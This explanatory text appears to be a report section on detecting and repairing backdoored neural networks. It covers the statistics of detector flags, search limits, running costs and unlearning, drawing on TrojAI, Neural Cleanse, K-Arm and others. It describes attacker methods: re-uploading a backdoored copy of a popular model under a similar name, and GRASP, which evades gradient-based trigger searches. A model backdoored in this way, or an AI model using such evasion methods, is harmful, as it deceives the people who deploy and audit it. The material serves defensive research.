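A defender who has enough labelled models can use both weight screening and trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights first, then searching for triggers in the suspicious ones.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

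If a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, its usefulness depends on how common backdoors are. Among 1,000 models, half of them backdoored, as in TrojAI, it flags 450 backdoored models and 50 clean ones, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, it flags 9 of those 10 along with 999 clean models, and less than 1% of its flags are right.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

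odds after a flag = odds before × (share of backdoored models flagged / share of clean models flagged).

Here the ratio is 0.9/0.1, so a flag multiplies the odds by 9. A noise-like result multiplies them by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth.

| Share of models with backdoors | Probability after a flag | Probability after a noise-like result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 0.11% |
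| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.011% |

Nobody knows which row applies to models in circulation. TrojAI used an even split to make testing efficient. Hidden triggers haven't so far turned up in real attacks, so the share of backdoored models in ordinary use is probably very low. It may be much higher for some sources. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. A defender should therefore worry more about a flag on a model from an unknown account with a name close to a popular model's than about the same flag on a model with a well-documented history.

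Some detectors also have a ratio lower than 9. In Liu and colleagues' tests on TrojAI's second round, Neural Cleanse had a ratio of only about 1.1, so a defender who started at even odds would end at a 52% probability that the model is backdoored. Adding Ex-Ray raised the ratio to about 3.5 and the probability to 78%.

If backdoors are rare, a defender mainly needs fewer false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 models is backdoored, a detector that catches 90% of backdoors has to keep its false alarm rate below about 0.09% for most of its flags to be correct. Demonstrating a rate this low would take more than 3,000 clean models, because a detector that raises no false alarms on n clean models could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/n. The secret test sets in TrojAI's image rounds had at most about 144 clean models each. A detector with no false alarms on 144 clean models could still have a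 false alarm rate of 2%, and at that rate only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

A second test can help if its mistakes have different causes. If two tests each multiply the odds of a backdoor by 9 and their errors are independent, two flags would multiply the odds by 81, raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 7.5%. Running the same search again adds much less, because it will probably find the same natural trigger in a clean model every time. Weight analysis is a better second test because a clean model can have a natural trigger without having unusual weights.

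These calculations treat every flag alike, although an extremely small trigger is stronger evidence than one just under the threshold.

### What a noise-like result leaves open

The one-ninth in the calculation depends on the detector catching 90% of all the backdoors a model might have. But a detector reaches 90% on the kinds of trigger in its test set, and it may miss nearly all triggers of other kinds.

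Suppose a defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, split equally between a small patch and a filter over the whole picture. The search catches 90% of patch backdoors. On filter backdoors it does no better than on clean models, flagging 10% of each. If it returns only noise-like patterns, the probabilities change like this:

| Possibility | Before the search | After a noise-like result |
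|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 5% | 0.6% |
| Filter backdoor | 5% | 5.2% |
| No backdoor | 90% | 94.2% |

The search has nearly ruled out a patch, but a filter has become slightly more likely because it makes up a larger share of the remaining possibilities. The total chance of a backdoor falls from 10% to 5.8%. A defender who applied the 90% to every kind of backdoor would have estimated 1.2%.

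DeBackdoor, by Popovic and colleagues, makes this limit explicit by having the defender list the types of trigger to search for, such as patches, blends, filters and warps. If the search finds nothing, that is evidence against only those types. A search without such a list has the same limit, but it's harder to see. For example, Neural Cleanse's standard search covers small, fixed patterns that work on pictures from nearly every class.

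Even triggers of the same type can differ in ways that affect whether a search finds them. Some TrojAI patches worked only on a certain part of the sign, and others only in a certain colour. A search that tries patches in the wrong place will miss the first kind, however well it optimizes them.

A noise-like result is even weaker evidence that a model is clean if the attacker knew which method the defender would use. Researchers in the programme developed GRASP, which can be added to ordinary attacks to make a model less tolerant of changes to the trigger. It evaded gradient-based searches, and the backdoor still worked.

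A useful record of a noise-like result lists the types and sizes of trigger the search covered, the original classes, the number of runs and the success rates reached. With these details, which a bare "no backdoor found" omits, another engineer can see what remains untested.

### Running time

The search can take so long that a defender has to choose which models to run it on. Wang and colleagues needed 5.2 hours on one graphics processor to search all 1,283 labels of their YouTube Face model, an average of 14.6 seconds per label. The larger face models have 2,622 labels, only twice as many, but would have taken up to 17 days. Each label takes about nine minutes because the pictures and the network are much bigger.

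On the YouTube Face model, Neural Cleanse's faster version took 75% less time because it completed the search for only 200 labels. After each step, it lists the 100 labels with the smallest triggers. It drops all but 200 labels once successive lists have had more than 50 labels in common for ten steps in a row. This first stage took 35 minutes, and completing the search for the 200 labels took another 44.

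The risk is that the target label is not yet on the list. In the face model, the target's rank settled after about 12 steps, but some targets stand out only later, as in one of the TrojAI models. K-Arm handles this by never dropping a label for good. It works on one label at a time, choosing the next by how small its trigger is and how quickly it has been shrinking. The choice is partly random, so a label that starts badly still gets more turns. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm takes 62% to 99% less time than Neural Cleanse and ABS, and is slightly more accurate. If those savings carried over to the face model, its 5.2 hours would fall to between about three minutes and two hours.

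The computing time is harder to justify when backdoors are rare. Screening 1,000 models at 5.2 hours each would take one processor about seven months. If one of them had a backdoor, the detector with a 90% true-positive rate and a 10% false-positive rate would probably flag it, along with about 100 clean models that someone would have to investigate. This is a good reason to run a faster test first. One program that uses simple weight statistics classified a whole TrojAI round of malware detectors in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. But on the object detectors of round 13, where it calculated many more statistics, it took 34 hours and reached an AUC of only 0.75.

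### After a suspicious result

The easiest next step is to stamp the synthesized trigger on images that the search didn't use. If the trigger fails on them, the search overfit the images it used. If it works, the defender has to decide whether to reject, guard or repair the model.

Rejecting the model is safest if a replacement is available. Wang and colleagues point out that one may not be, for instance if the task is unusual or the defender can't get the original training data.

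A filter can protect the model in the meantime. Wang and colleagues built one that blocks any picture that strongly activates the neurons associated with the synthesized trigger. With the threshold set to block 5% of clean pictures, it missed fewer than 2% of pictures with the planted trigger in the four models backdoored through poisoned data. In the two Trojan models, whose planted triggers look nothing like the synthesized ones, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

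To repair a model, the defender can make it unlearn the trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training pictures, stamped the synthesized trigger on a fifth of these and left all the labels correct. They then trained each model on this set for one pass. A stop sign with the trigger was still labeled a stop sign, so to match the labels, the model had to stop changing its output when the trigger appeared. For comparison, they retrained the models on clean pictures only. The table shows how often the attacker's trigger worked.

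| Model | Before | After unlearning | After clean retraining | Accuracy on clean pictures, before → after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% → 97.69% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% → 92.91% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% → 97.90% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% → 97.38% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80% → 79.20% |
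| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% → 78.80% |

In the first four models, retraining on clean data barely weakened the backdoor, so nearly all of the improvement from unlearning came from the synthesized trigger. This is a practical benefit of trigger inversion that weight analysis lacks. In the Trojan models, clean retraining accounted for most or all of the improvement, which explains how unlearning could succeed on Trojan Square, where switching off neurons had failed.

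The repair needs more data than many defenders have. Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the traffic-sign training set, about 3,500 pictures, and the whole PubFig training set because it was so small. They found that the amount of data generally mattered little, but they don't report results for a defender with only ten pictures per class.

Repair can also reduce accuracy, as it did by 3.6 percentage points for the traffic-sign model. That is a small loss if it removes a real backdoor. But if backdoors are as rare as 1 in 1,000, more than 99% of flagged models are clean, and a defender who repaired every flagged model would mostly be giving up accuracy for no benefit, except where unlearning also weakens a natural trigger.

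Afterwards, the defender can repeat the search to see whether any label still has a small trigger. This can uncover a second trigger for the same label, but it can't confirm that the planted trigger has stopped working, since the defender has never seen it. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing backdoors an unsolved problem.

TrojAI measured repairs by fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that a repair removes multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary accuracy that it keeps. By this measure, unlearning on the traffic signs would score 0.96. On a set of clean and backdoored language models, the best entry on TrojAI's leaderboard in late 2024 scored 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the organizers' example program. After the best entry's repairs, the planted triggers still worked 66% of the time on average.
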